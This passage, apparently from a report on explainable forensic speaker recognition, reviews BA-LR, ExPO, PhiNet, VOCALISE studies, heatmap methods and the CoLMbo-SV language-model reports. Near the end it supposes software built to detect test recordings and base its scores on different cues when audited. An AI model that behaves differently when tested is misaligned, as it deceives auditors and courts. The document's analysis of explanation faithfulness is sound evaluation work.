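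The input is again two recordings. A neural network trained to distinguish about 6,000 people produces 256 numbers for each recording, and its last layer sets many of them to zero. The software replaces each nonzero number with 1 and discards positions that are always zero. Each recording is then represented by a list of 205 attributes, marked present or absent.

The training recordings supply three quantities for each attribute:

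- **Typicality (T)** is the share of pairs of speakers who both have the attribute.
- **Drop-out (o)** is the chance that the attribute is missing from one recording of a speaker who shows it in others.
- **Drop-in (d)** is the chance that the software detects the attribute wrongly, for instance because of noise. The researchers set it to 0.26 × T, choosing the factor that worked best on the training data.

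The overall likelihood ratio is the product of the ratios for the individual attributes:

LR = LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LR₂₀₅

If an attribute is present in both recordings, its ratio is:

LRᵢ = (1 + dᵢ²) / [Tᵢ × (1 − oᵢ + dᵢ)²]

For a rare attribute, with a typicality of 0.1 and a drop-out of 0.2, this gives about 15. If the typicality is 0.5, it gives about 2.4, because two different speakers would often share the attribute. In the doctoral defence slides *Deep modeling based on voice attributes for explainable speaker recognition*, Ben-Amor (2024) reports that an attribute found in only one recording always lowers the overall ratio, and that one absent from both hardly changes it.

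Oddly, the formula gives a shared attribute more weight when the software misses that attribute more often. If the drop-out of the rare attribute rises from 0.2 to 0.5, its ratio rises from about 15 to about 36. This happens because the formula treats a match between two recordings of the same speaker as certain, but allows for drop-out when the speakers are different. A juror would be unlikely to notice this, but a defence expert could, because the formula is public. The expert could then ask for the result to be recalculated, but with an ordinary embedding they would have no comparable step to dispute.

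### When two attributes are really one

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the attributes are independent under each hypothesis about the speakers. Suppose three attributes have ratios of 4, 4 and 0.5, which multiply to 8. If the first two always appear together because they respond to the same feature of the voice, the second adds no information, and the correct product is 4 × 0.5 = 2. With prior odds of 1 to 10, a ratio of 8 gives a probability of about 44% that the suspect made the call, while a ratio of 2 gives about 17%.

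The error grows quickly with more attributes. Twenty shared attributes with a ratio of 1.5 each give a product of about 3,300. If they are really ten attributes counted twice, the correct figure is about 58.

Ben-Amor and colleagues found fairly low correlations between pairs of attributes, measured before the software turned the numbers into ones and zeros. They accept that the remaining correlation could still inflate the final ratio. The low correlations are reassuring, but many small overlaps can add up across 205 factors.

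Their remedy is to give each attribute a weight, learned by logistic regression from pairs of known origin. The method pushes the weights of unhelpful attributes to zero, and on intercepted calls it kept between 101 and 128 of the 205 attributes. This reduces double counting and shortens the explanation, but the user must also understand a weight as well as a ratio. The published formula also allows negative weights, so a shared attribute could count against a match.

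### BA-LR on police-style recordings

Ben-Amor and colleagues also tested BA-LR on forensically realistic recordings from NFI-FRIDA, a Netherlands Forensic Institute database in which 302 Dutch men hold telephone conversations indoors and outdoors. Several devices recorded the same speech, including a headset, a distant microphone that imitates a poor police interview recording, and a telephone interception system used in real investigations. The ranges below cover the different recording sessions.

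| Recording | Equal error rate, ordinary system | BA-LR | BA-LR with learned weights | Cllr of BA-LR before calibration | Cllr after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 0.3–1.0% | 0.4–1.2% | 0.5–1.9% | 0.59–0.64 | 0.03–0.08 |
| Distant microphone | 1.4–1.6% | 2.1–4.3% | 2.4–2.8% | 1.7–8.3 | 0.10–0.16 |
| Intercepted telephone | 8.2–11.1% | 10.1–12.6% | 7.2–7.8% | 8.8–10.2 | 0.38–0.45 |

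Switching from headset recordings to intercepted calls raised the error rate far more than replacing the ordinary system with BA-LR did. The weighted version of BA-LR did better than the ordinary system on intercepted calls, but the comparison favoured it because its weights came from other speakers in the same database, whereas the ordinary system had no Dutch police-style recordings to learn from. The BA-LR figures are also probably optimistic because they come from the best of 15 random divisions of the speakers.

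The Cllr values matter more for evidence. A system that gives no information has a Cllr of 1. On intercepted calls, uncalibrated BA-LR did much worse, with a Cllr of about 9 or 10, even though every factor in its calculation was open to inspection.

Calibration repaired most of this, but it also changes the explanation. It multiplies the logarithm of the overall ratio by one constant and adds another. If it halves the logarithm, the ratios of 4, 4 and 0.5 become 2, 2 and about 0.7, and the reported result is 2.8 instead of 8. If the display still showed the original ratios, a juror who multiplied them would get a different answer from the expert's. The added constant would also introduce a factor that belongs to no attribute. A court display would therefore need to show the calibrated factors and explain the constant. A list of the attributes that mattered most could be enough for an officer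 using the match as a lead.

### What is attribute 9?

Ben-Amor's slides show an imagined display for a court in which nasality is rare, reliable and has the biggest weight, contributing a factor of 10 to a likelihood ratio of 50. The real system produces a bar chart of numbered attributes, each raising or lowering the result. The network learned these attributes itself while being trained to separate speakers, so they did not come with names.

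In *Describing the phonetics in the underlying speech attributes*, Ben-Amor, Bonastre and colleagues described each speech attribute by comparing recordings that had it with recordings from speakers who never showed it. They measured 88 properties of the sound, including pitch, loudness and the resonances of the vocal tract, and trained a decision tree to separate the two groups. The properties that helped the tree most became the attribute's description.

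The trees' accuracy on the training recordings ranged from 60% to 97%, depending on the attribute, and fell by an average of 11 percentage points on new recordings. They did best on rare attributes, which is useful because those carry the most weight. A separate statistical method picked about 80% of the same properties.

These descriptions are a post-hoc explanation added to a built-in one. The bar for attribute 9 shows exactly how much that attribute contributed to the result, but the description of what attribute 9 represents comes from another model, which can be wrong. The descriptions are also still technical. The researchers say that interpreting the combinations of properties requires human expertise, and Ben-Amor's slides list the lack of a higher-level interpretation for people without phonetic training as a weakness.

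In *Using gender, phonation and age to interpret automatically discovered speech attributes*, Millot, Ponchard and colleagues (2025) tried to interpret the attributes in more familiar terms. They used them to predict each speaker's gender, age group and type of voice (creaky, breathy or ordinary) in recordings of 79 French speakers.

| Trait | Accuracy from all attributes | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
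| Gender | 86% | 50% |
| Type of voice | 49% | 33% |
| Age group | 45% | 33% |

The attributes clearly carry information about gender, but the evidence for age and type of voice is weaker. The test set had only 86 extracts from 16 speakers. With only the ten most useful attributes for each task, accuracy rose to 91% for gender and 60% for age but fell to 41% for type of voice.

Even the gender result would not justify labelling an attribute "female", because an attribute that responds to high pitch can help to predict gender but would also be present for some men. Millot and colleagues describe the nature of the attributes as "far from interpretable". *Functionnally-grounded evaluation of dimensional interpretability in sparse speaker representations* (Saget, Dugué and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed a benchmark for whether the individual numbers in such representations are interpretable.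 The benchmark relies on calculated measures, so it can help developers choose between models but cannot show that a juror would understand one.

### Comparing voices sound by sound

Speech sounds already have names, which avoids much of this difficulty. Phoneticians comparing two recordings by hand often examine how each speaker pronounces particular vowels and consonants. In *ExPO*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a network that makes similar comparisons.

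A phoneme recogniser first marks where each sound begins and ends. It distinguishes 39 English sounds and labels everything else "non-verbal". An ordinary speaker recognition network, ECAPA-TDNN, turns short slices of the recording into numbers, and ExPO averages these over all the slices of the same sound. Ma and colleagues call each average a phonetic trait. In the invented call, the *n* sounds in "Brno" and "nine" would go into one average. The user sees how similar the two recordings are for each sound they share, next to pictures of the sound. For one pair of recordings of the same speaker, the similarities shown for individual sounds were about 0.96 or 0.97, and the final score was 0.914.

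ExPO loses little accuracy. Its equal error rate on a standard VoxCeleb test was 1.55%, compared with 1.28% for ECAPA-TDNN. But it computes the final score as an ordinary system does, by combining all the traits into one speaker embedding for each recording and comparing the embeddings. The score is therefore not calculated from the similarities shown on the screen.

Ma and colleagues tested how well the display matches the decision by using the average of the displayed similarities as a score. This score had an error rate of 6.78%, compared with 21.2% for the same sound-by-sound comparison inside the ordinary network, so the special training did make the traits more informative. But if each score uses its own equal-error threshold, the display and the decision must disagree on at least 5% of pairs. In those cases an officer could see mostly similar sounds beside a verdict of "different speakers",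 or the reverse.

The non-verbal category also separated speakers unexpectedly well. Ma and colleagues suggest that laughter, breathing, coughing and rhythm may carry information about identity. Background noise could also contribute, because the category includes anything the recogniser cannot classify as a speech sound. An officer would need to replay those passages to check whether it did.

### Making the sounds decide

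The same group's next design removes the separate embedding comparison. In PhiNet, which Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhiNet*, present as a correction of this weakness, the sounds on the screen produce the score. The network compares the two traits for each sound, converts their similarity into a positive or negative value s, and multiplies it by a weight w between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights, which are the same for every pair of recordings. The final score is:

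score = tanh(Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ)

The sums cover the sounds that occur in both recordings, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose two recordings share only *n*, with a value of 2 and a weight of 1, and *v*, with a value of −1 and a weight of 0.5. The weighted average is (2 − 0.5) / 1.5 = 1, and the score is about 0.76. Without *n*, the score would be about −0.76. An officer could see that the match depended on the *n* sounds and play them.

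For one real pair of different speakers in the paper, *f* had a value of 1.41 in favour of a match but a weight of only 0.01, so it barely affected the score of −0.975. Overall, *n*, *s* and *m* had the highest weights, while *b*, *p* and *h* had almost none. The high weights for *n* and *m* fit the view among forensic phoneticians that nasal sounds are especially informative about a speaker, though they disagree about sounds such as *s*.

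PhiNet's error rate was 4.19% on the same VoxCeleb test. An ECAPA-TDNN network that Ma and colleagues trained in the same way had an error rate of 2.65%, and the publicly released version of ECAPA-TDNN had 1.22%. They call PhiNet's performance comparable, which is generous given that its error rate was about 1.6 times that of the network they trained and 3.4 times that of the released version.

The arithmetic is faithful by design because the system calculates its result from the displayed values and weights. It is uncertain whether the value labelled *n* really comes from the *n* sounds. To test this, Ma and colleagues cut one sound at a time from the recording, then restored it and removed only its trait from the calculation. If the trait held information from that sound alone, both removals should change the error rate by the same amount.

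Removing highly weighted sounds did more damage in both tests, as expected, but the two kinds of removal did not have the same effect. The researchers attribute this to the network using a wider stretch of speech than the sound itself, so the trait for *n* in "nine" also contains something of the vowel beside it. With more training data, the mismatch rose from 0.079 to 0.110 on one difficult test set, where 0 would mean perfect agreement, while the error rate fell from 6.9% to 4.9%. The more accurate version therefore had less trustworthy labels. The test also averages over many pairs, so it does not measure how misleading the labels are in a particular case.

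Short recordings create another problem. The words "Tell Pavel to be in Brno at nine" last about two seconds. When Ma and colleagues cut their test recordings to two seconds, the error rate of one version rose from 5.7% to 12.0%. A version trained on five-second samples did even worse, at 19.2%. The weights helped to show that this version depended heavily on a few sounds that a short recording may not contain. This practical benefit of a readable design is for developers.

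The invented case would also mix languages. If the police recorded the suspect's known voice in Czech, a recogniser built around English sounds would have to fit Czech speech into English categories. The screen might then show a comparison of two *r* sounds that a Czech speaker would consider different sounds.

### The price in accuracy

Researchers tested all the designs on VoxCeleb recordings, but they trained their systems differently and did not all use the same pairs. The figures within each row can be compared, but comparisons between rows are only rough.

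| Design | What the user sees | Error rate, ordinary system | Error rate, readable design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attributes | Similarity of gender, age, nationality and profession | 1.8% | 18% |
| BA-LR | A likelihood ratio for each numbered attribute | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| ExPO | Similarity of each sound | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| PhiNet | A value and a weight for each sound | 2.6% | 4.2% |

ExPO loses the least accuracy because its display does not limit what the decision can use. The other designs lose more because their decisions can use only the quantities they display. *CoLMbo-SV* gives this bottleneck as a reason to explain an ordinary system afterwards instead. The same paper lists error rates of 0.17% to 0.90% for current ordinary systems on a VoxCeleb test, so the gap to the best available system is wider than most of these rows suggest.

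The loss of accuracy varies, however. A later version of BA-LR in Ben-Amor's slides cut its error rate to 2.46%, against 1.37% for the ordinary system. ECAPA-TDNN's error rate ranges from 0.90% to 3.54% across these papers, depending on how it was trained and tested, so some of the apparent loss from making a system readable may come from less developed training methods.

A less accurate system gives police more false matches when they are looking for leads. If an officer compares a suspect with 500 strangers, an error rate of 1.4% gives about 7 false matches and one of 3.7% gives about 18. The explanations would be worth having only if they helped the officer quickly reject the 11 or so extra matches. A laboratory preparing evidence compares far fewer voices and has more time, so it might accept a somewhat less accurate system if the defence can examine the calculation and the likelihood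 ratios are well calibrated. The laboratory could not find the match with an ordinary system and then present PhiNet's display as the reason, because the display would explain PhiNet's result and not the one that led police to the suspect.

### Could a lay person use these displays?

Netzorg, Yu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Towards an Interpretable Representation of Speaker Identity via Perceptual Voice Qualities* that non-experts often describe speech only by gender or age. The personal-attribute system gives its reasons in these terms, which are the worst at separating speakers. A juror would immediately understand "both speakers are Czech men" and might give it far too much weight.

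BA-LR's attributes separate speakers much better, but a juror would not understand a chart headed "attribute 9", and an expert has to interpret the phonetic description. As a compromise, Netzorg and colleagues propose using voice qualities that listeners can hear, adapted from a protocol for assessing voice disorders. Terms such as "breathy" may be easier to learn than a list of 88 measurements, but Millot and colleagues found it hard to set a clear threshold for calling an extract breathy or creaky, even with three expert judges.

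Sound-by-sound displays let anyone play the passages. An officer could discover that the recogniser had labelled a cough as a consonant, or that another person was talking at that moment. But a single *n* usually lasts less than a tenth of a second, and an untrained listener does not know how much one person's *n* varies from call to call, so the display would be more useful for finding faulty comparisons than for justifying valid ones.

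None of these papers describes a test of its display with investigators, lawyers or jurors. Wu and colleagues believe that comparing personal attributes is closer to human reasoning, and Ma and colleagues expect PhiNet to help users examine a result more critically, but these are still predictions. The personal-attribute system, ExPO and PhiNet also lack tests on forensic recordings. *BA-LR*, a software library from the French research institute Inria, offers improved models based on Ben-Amor's work, so a laboratory with its own recordings could now test that design both on forensic recordings and with the people who would use it.

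## Can a system that was not built to explain itself be explained afterwards?

VOCALISE, a speaker recognition program that forensic laboratories around the world use in casework, compares speaker embeddings, as Autocrime does. Unlike readable designs such as BA-LR and PhiNet, it does not calculate a result from parts that a user can inspect, so any explanation has to come afterwards. Researchers can experiment on the software to learn how it behaves in general, or analyse a single result to estimate what it depended on.

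### When a voice changes

In *Automatic speaker recognition with variation across vocal conditions*, Hughes, Wormald and colleagues (2023) tested VOCALISE by controlling how people spoke. Six male phoneticians read the same passage in 17 ways, including whispering, speaking fast, imitating other accents and holding a pen between the teeth. Each did this in three sessions at least a week apart. All the recordings came from the same kind of microphone in an echo-free room, so differences in equipment could not explain the results.

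When both recordings used the same way of speaking, the software separated the speakers very well, although its likelihood ratios for whispered speech were badly calibrated. Comparing a normal voice with a changed one was harder:

| Normal voice compared with | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Whisper, high pitch, lowered larynx | Above 1 (worse than no information) |
| Pen between the teeth, pinched nose, tongue pulled back, tongue tip curled back | 0.5 to 1 |
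| Other accents, fast speech, low pitch, breathy or creaky voice | Below 0.5 |

In the badly calibrated comparisons, the likelihood ratios generally shifted towards "different speakers", even when the same man had made both recordings. Whispering is therefore more likely to cause a missed match than a false one, so an officer should not rule out a suspect because a whispered call did not match his voice.

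Hughes and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much of the sound each change affects. An imitated accent alters particular vowels and consonants, while a lowered larynx changes the shape of the vocal tract and therefore nearly every sound the person makes. The calibration recordings contained only normal voices, so adding whispered ones should reduce part of the error.

The man with the worst high-pitch results had raised his larynx as well as his pitch. Others had tried to raise only their pitch, and the researchers suspect that this alone may do little harm. Blaming the software's errors on high pitch would therefore have named the wrong cause, even in a controlled experiment with expert speakers.

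### Difficult speakers and difficult recordings

In ordinary telephone conversations, the same software works much better for some people than for others. Hughes, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring individual speaker behaviour within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system*, tested 48 men and 46 women speaking British English. For men, the equal error rate was 3.0% and the overall Cllr was 0.13; for women, they were 2.6% and 0.11. But about 15% of the speakers had a Cllr above 0.2, and one man's was above 1.2.

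To find out why, the researchers removed one class of speech sounds at a time. Vowels make up about 39% of speech, so removing them also leaves less material to analyse. The researchers therefore compared each result with the effect of removing the same proportion of speech at random. Removing vowels usually did the most harm, while removing consonants such as *s* and *t* improved the results for most people. For the speakers the software handled worst, it generally made little difference which sounds were missing.

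Pitch and voice quality, such as breathiness or creakiness, did not predict which speakers would be difficult. One recording caused most of the errors for the man with the highest Cllr. He was talking to his mother in that recording and to someone his own age or standing in the others, so he may have changed his style of speech.

In *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems*, Harrington, Hughes and Harrison (2025) ran four generations of software on the recordings of the 48 men. The equal error rate fell from 44.5% to 23.5% and then to 3.0%, but rose to 7.0% with the newest design, ECAPA-TDNN. They suspect that narrow-band telephone sound put ECAPA-TDNN at a disadvantage. Men who were difficult for one generation tended to be difficult for the next.

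The best of the four systems separated 38 of the 48 men perfectly. Of the remaining ten, eight had a single recording that matched poorly with their others. These recordings differed in background noise, distance from the microphone, voice quality or vocal effort, in various combinations, and the researchers have not isolated the causes. A speaker who seems difficult to recognise may often have just one difficult recording, which a laboratory can sometimes replace.

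### What speaker embeddings contain

Researchers can also examine the embeddings themselves. In *Interpreting hierarchical organisation of speaker embeddings*, Xu, Wang and Plumbley (2026) built a tree of clusters from embeddings of four-second clips from 40 celebrities by repeatedly joining the closest groups. Clusters matched the speakers' gender almost perfectly (0.9997, where 1 is a perfect fit) and their nationality fairly well (0.77), even though the network had learned only to tell individuals apart.

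The result for gender is convincing, but the one for nationality is weaker than it looks. The 40 speakers fall into 13 combinations of nationality and gender, with about three people in each, so a cluster labelled "India and male" may reflect a few voices more than anything Indian men have in common.

Šuch, Azeem and colleagues, in *Explainability of speaker recognition system via phonetic traits*, looked for phonetic meaning in the embeddings of the network ECAPA-TDNN. They arranged 630 American speakers on a map according to how easily the embeddings separated them. The main axis of the map roughly divided men from women. For the 177 speakers with suitable measurements, two resonances of the vowel in "she" accounted for 68% of the variation along that axis. These resonances depend partly on the length of the vocal tract, which is shorter in women on average. The calculation pooled men and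 women, so much of the 68% may come from the difference between the sexes, which cannot help to distinguish two men.

Correlations can also suggest a cause that an experiment does not support. *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 networks on short phrases from ten women who spoke Cantonese and English. Speech rate was among the features most strongly related to the networks' similarity scores. Yet when the phoneticians deliberately spoke faster, VOCALISE still performed well. The different systems and speakers may explain this, but a correlation across ten people saying a few phrases may also arise because speech rate varies with something else that the network uses. The strongest correlates also changed with the language, so a finding from English recordings may not apply to a comparison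 in Czech.

### From the whole system to one match

Suppose the software gives a high score when it compares the call about Pavel and Brno with the suspect's known recording. An expert could truthfully explain that the network represents gender, that vowels usually help it recognise speakers and that whispering makes this harder. These statements would be just as true if the score had been low, so they don't explain why this call matched and another call by a man of the same age did not.

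Average results also don't hold for every speaker. Including vowels improved results for nearly everyone in the 2024 experiment, but made them worse for four men. The researchers say a crucial open question is whether anyone can predict from a single case that a speaker will be among the problematic 15%.

General findings still help practitioners decide whether to run a comparison and how to test it. For example, a practitioner who hears whispering can look for another recording or calibrate with whispered speech. Explaining a particular match requires a method that starts from the two recordings compared and their score.

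### How a heatmap works

A heatmap is usually drawn over a spectrogram, a picture of sound in which time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top and colour shows energy. The heatmap's warm colours mark the areas that supposedly mattered most to the result. Programs produce heatmaps in two main ways.

**Perturbing the input** means hiding parts of the recording and measuring how the result changes. *SPES* (2024), a method for explaining speech-to-text, divides the spectrogram into patches that follow its visible shapes, at three levels of detail. It then blanks many combinations of patches to find which ones affect the output. If a voice comparison scored 14, a program like this might find that the score drops to 9 without the vowel in "nine" but only to 13.8 without a stretch of engine noise. The vowel would then get the warmer colour. The analyst only has to run the software,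 so this works even if the supplier keeps the network secret, but it takes a lot of computing.

**Tracing the output back** requires access to the network. A network processes the spectrogram in layers, and each layer contains channels, which are grids of numbers that respond to different patterns in the sound. The program calculates a gradient for each number, meaning how much the result would change if that number rose slightly. GradCAM and LayerCAM, two widely used methods, combine the same ingredients differently:

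GradCAM value at a point = Σ (average gradient of the channel × number at the point)

LayerCAM value at a point = Σ (gradient at the point × number at the point)

The sums cover all channels, and both methods replace negative totals with zero. Suppose a layer has one channel with a value of 2 at each of two moments. The gradient is 3 at the first moment and −1 at the second. GradCAM uses the average gradient, 1, and gives both moments a value of 2. LayerCAM gives the first moment a value of 6 and the second a value of 0. Both calculations are correct, but a user would see two equally important moments on one map and only one important moment on the other.

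Speaker heatmaps are also limited for forensic work because the main studies explain how a network picks one speaker from a list, whereas a voice comparison depends on two recordings. A map of the call could highlight the vowel in "nine" without showing whether its similarity to the suspect's vowel raised the score.

### Reading a heatmap of speech

With a photograph, anyone can see whether a heatmap highlights a gun or the background. Speech is harder because information about identity is spread across nearly all frequencies and moments, as Li, Li and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition*. They tried three methods on a speaker network and found no clear patterns in the maps. *Explainable deepfake and spoofing detection* (2022) reported the same difficulty with a detector of fake speech, whose heatmap values were scattered over the whole spectrogram.

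A timeline may be easier to use. *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026) adds up the values at each moment and smooths them over about 120 milliseconds. People then inspect the recording and label the highlighted passages as, for example, a breath, silence, line noise or a particular speech sound. They can also choose "unclear", so they don't have to invent a reason. For a voice match, an officer could replay the highlighted passages without learning to read a spectrogram. The label would still be a person's interpretation, and a passage marked "breath" might have mattered because of a hum underneath it.

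### Testing a heatmap

One way to test a heatmap is to use a task where the right answer is known. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (2024) describes adding a burst of noise to recordings and training a network to detect it. In the example shown, the heatmap clearly marked the burst. Passing this test is a reasonable minimum requirement, but a burst of noise has a definite beginning and end, unlike the features that identify a person.

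For real recordings, researchers often blank the warmest areas of the map first and measure how quickly the network's accuracy falls. If the map is faithful, blanking those areas should reduce accuracy sharply. Researchers must also compare this with random blanking, because any holes in a spectrogram can cause a network to make errors. Li and colleagues found that random blanking also reduced accuracy quickly.

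The researchers added a stricter test by joining recordings of different people. When the target is speaker A, the map should highlight only A's speech. With A's speech placed between two passages by speaker B, the network identified A 15% of the time. This rose to 45% when the researchers suppressed the parts of the recording that LayerCAM's maps did not highlight, but stayed at 17% or less with maps from the other two methods. They concluded that LayerCAM was the only reliable method of the three. *How phonemes contribute to deep speaker models?* (2024) adopted it but checked its results against maps made by hiding parts of the input.

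More recent work makes that conclusion less certain. In *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, Xu, Plumbley and Wang (2026) placed two speakers side by side in one spectrogram and used LayerCAM and GradCAM to explain each speaker in turn. They also ran a blanking test, in which a higher score is better, on a larger set of recordings.

| Method and layer | Heat on the left when explaining the left speaker | Heat on the left when explaining the right speaker | Blanking score |
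|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM, first layer | 52% | 46% | 15.5 |
| GradCAM, first layer | 50% | 53% | 10.1 |
| LayerCAM, last layer | 58% | 48% | 9.5 |
| GradCAM, last layer | 76% | 20% | 10.1 |

Only the last-layer GradCAM map clearly shifted its highlighting to the correct speaker when the researchers switched speakers. The first-layer maps hardly changed, so they revealed little about the decision. But the first-layer LayerCAM map did best in the blanking test. Xu and colleagues think the test favours first-layer maps because they trace the fine lines of speech in the spectrogram, while last-layer maps are coarser and also cover silence. Blanking along the lines of speech damages any recording, whichever speaker the network is trying to identify.

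The two-speaker figures come from a single example, and the 2022 study used a different network, a GradCAM variant, and maps combined from several layers. The two studies therefore do not directly contradict each other, but they show that a method cannot be called reliable without naming the network, the layer and the test. Xu and colleagues doubt whether such maps have much practical use yet.

A map can also be stable without being faithful, so a laboratory that gets the same map every time has shown only that its method is repeatable. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) examined a map of how much attention a fake-speech detector gave to each of its layers. The average map barely changed across 200 random resamplings of the test recordings, and the cell with the highest value was always the same. The researchers then tested whether the map was faithful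 by checking whether removing the layers with the most attention raised the error rate most. It did in one test domain but not in the other.

### Explaining a match in words

CoLMbo-SV, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented in September 2026, produces a written report instead of a picture. It takes two recordings and uses a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to compare the voices and conclude that the speakers are the same or different. Information from the recordings reaches the conclusion along three paths:

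- **The full embeddings.** A speaker recognition network represents each voice with 192 numbers. These go directly to a small decision network, and a summary of how they compare goes to the language model.
- **A compressed version.** Another network, the mapper, converts each embedding into 32 units that the language model can process like words. This loses some of the detail that separates speakers.
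- **Measurements.** Separate software measures 18 properties of each recording, including pitch, background noise, breathiness and the resonances of the vocal tract. The language model receives the values as ordinary text.

The third path made a large difference. In one example, the two recordings had mean pitches of 146.4 and 356.1 hertz. The report gave 111.2 and 206.2 hertz when the researchers supplied the measurements as compressed units, but it gave the correct figures when they supplied them as text.

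This design does not base the decision on a short list of named features, but it still reduces accuracy. CoLMbo-SV has an equal error rate of 0.99% on a VoxCeleb test, compared with 0.34% for the speaker recognition network inside it. If an officer compared a suspect with 500 strangers at these error rates, the network alone would produce about two false matches and CoLMbo-SV about five. On a second collection of recordings, the rates were 3.39% for CoLMbo-SV and 0.87% for the network.

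The equal error rate also makes the written conclusions look better than they are. The researchers calculated it by trying every possible threshold on the language model's relative scores for "same" and "different". In a sample of 600 pairs, the conclusion that a user would read was correct 94% of the time, and the other reports ended with a wrong conclusion or none.

### Are the reported numbers right?

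According to *CoLMbo-SV*, 82% of the numbers in the reports match the measurements. A report contains about 100 numbers, so around 18 are wrong, and only 0.2% of reports have every number right.

The check is also lenient, accepting any number within 0.5 or within 5% of any measurement from either recording. A report that swapped the two speakers' pitch values would pass. Almost any value for breathiness would also pass, since the measurements in one sample report were 0.51 and 0.55. A practitioner would need to check that each number belongs to the right feature and the right recording.

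CoLMbo-SV's training data raises a different concern, because the model learned from examples of how to justify a known answer. The researchers built VoxReason, which has 40,000 training pairs of recordings, each with measurements and an example report. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote these reports after being told whether both recordings came from the same speaker. The researchers knew that language models tend to make up a justification for an answer they have been given, so they filtered out reports with too many unsupported numbers. The filter could remove invented measurements, but it could not make the remaining ones the reasons for a decision.

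Its confidence statements deserve particular caution. In one sample, a user asked only about breathiness. The report found that the two values differed no more than one person's recordings often do and concluded "same speaker, high confidence". Many pairs of different people would also have breathiness values that close. A likelihood ratio would account for this, but the report's calculation does not, and the researchers did not test whether the confidence labels were accurate.

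### Does the report give the real reasons?

A report can describe two voices correctly and still omit what decided the result. *CoLMbo-SV* tests this in three steps on the same 600 pairs.

The researchers first checked which of 20 features the embeddings contain. For each feature, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from two embeddings which recording had the higher value. Guessing would be right half the time. The probe was right 90.5% of the time for mean pitch, but only 60% for speaking rate and 56% to 57% for voice onset time, the delay between releasing a consonant such as *t* and starting to voice the next sound. Fourteen features passed the researchers' 70% threshold. Speaking rate and voice onset time did not, but the reports still discuss them.

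They then estimated which features the conclusion was sensitive to. Each successful probe gives a direction in which the embeddings change as the feature changes. The researchers calculated how much a small shift in that direction would change the conclusion and compared this with the effect of shifts in 200 random directions. All 14 features influenced the written conclusion more than expected by chance. They included background noise and the proportion of the recording that contained speech, so the conclusion depended on the recordings as well as the voices.

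The small decision network that receives the full embeddings was sensitive to only two of the features, both related to how much the pitch varies. One system can therefore reach two decisions about the same pair for different reasons, so explaining one decision would not explain the other.

Finally, the researchers checked whether each report mentioned the three features that mattered most for its pair. The reports mentioned 52.3% of these features, compared with 49.6% of the top three features of another pair chosen at random. A report was therefore hardly more likely to mention the features that mattered for its own pair than those that mattered for a different one.

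Telling the language model which features to discuss barely changed its reports. When the researchers named each pair's three most important features in the prompt, the reports mentioned 52.2% of them, practically the same share as before. In 79% of cases, the new report covered exactly the same set of features as the old one, because the system had learned to use a standard list from its training examples.

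This test is more informative than the 82% figure because it compares each report with a report that should not fit. But it has limits, most of which the researchers state. It is a sensitivity analysis, which estimates the effect of small shifts in the embedding without changing the recordings. The directions for pitch and resonance may partly represent the speaker's sex. A feature counts as discussed if the report names it, even if the report describes it wrongly. The recordings were read speech and interviews, with no telephone calls or forensic field recordings.

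A laboratory could get more direct evidence by changing the recordings, for example by raising the pitch of one and checking whether the conclusion changes as the report implies it should. This is also difficult, because changing one property of a voice can change others, as the phonetician with the raised larynx demonstrated.

### When explanations disagree

Zocholl and colleagues at Europol demonstrate the general problem by applying four explanation methods to the same picture, model and output. They got four clearly different heatmaps. Two methods perturbed the input and two traced the output back, but even methods of the same type produced different heatmaps.

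They call this anecdotal, and a single image cannot show how often it happens. The arithmetic of GradCAM and LayerCAM shows why it can happen. Methods define importance differently. One measures the effect of removing a patch, another the effect of slightly changing a number inside the network. Zocholl and colleagues do not expect a theoretical solution. Practitioners either use several methods or choose one for its mathematical properties or because they prefer it.

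Using several explanation methods is sensible, but agreement between them is only modest reassurance. Two methods might agree just because both highlight speech and ignore silence. Disagreement is more informative, since it shows that the user should not rely on any one method's output.

Disagreement also creates room for manipulation. Xu and colleagues' heatmap study produced eight maps for each recording by applying two methods to four layers. An expert who saw all eight could choose the one that best suited a case, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. The expert would prevent this by fixing the method, layer and settings before the comparison and keeping every map.

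A dishonest supplier could, in principle, build software that behaves differently when it is being tested. Perturbation methods blank out parts of a recording, which makes it look unlike ordinary speech. A program could detect such recordings and base its scores on vowels, then rely on line noise in real cases. Zocholl and colleagues mention adversarial attacks among the risks of explanation methods but give no experiment, and the studies of speaker recognition described here do not test for deliberate manipulation. An auditor could make this deception harder by using natural changes, such as the same person speaking over a different telephone line, instead of blanking out parts of the recording.

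### What a laboratory can test, and what will remain uncertain

Examiners can test for several of these weaknesses before using a method in a case. Replacing the network's learned numbers with random ones should change the map completely. If it doesn't, the map reflects the recording and not what the network learned. Switching the speaker that the map is supposed to explain should move the highlighted areas. Repeating the analysis shows whether the results are stable, and a second program can check the figures in a written report by measuring them again.

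A laboratory can also test an explanation of a single match. Suppose a heatmap highlights half a second of the invented call, and the score falls from 14 to 10 when the analyst removes it. The analyst then goes back to the full call and repeats the test 100 times, each time removing a different half-second of speech chosen at random. If only two of those cuts lower the score as much, the highlighted passage probably mattered more than most other passages. This test uses the same kind of control as the experiment on vowels and consonants, and it needs no access to the network's internals.

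The test would not show why the passage mattered. The network may have responded to the man's vowel, the engine noise behind it or the sound of the telephone line, and cutting the passage removes all three at once. Nobody has a known correct explanation to check against, because the network produced no written record of why it gave its result.

Any readable explanation also loses some information. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes information about identity as spread across the recording and represented differently by different kinds of model. A short explanation has to leave most of that information out, and one complete enough to reproduce the score would be as hard to read as the network.

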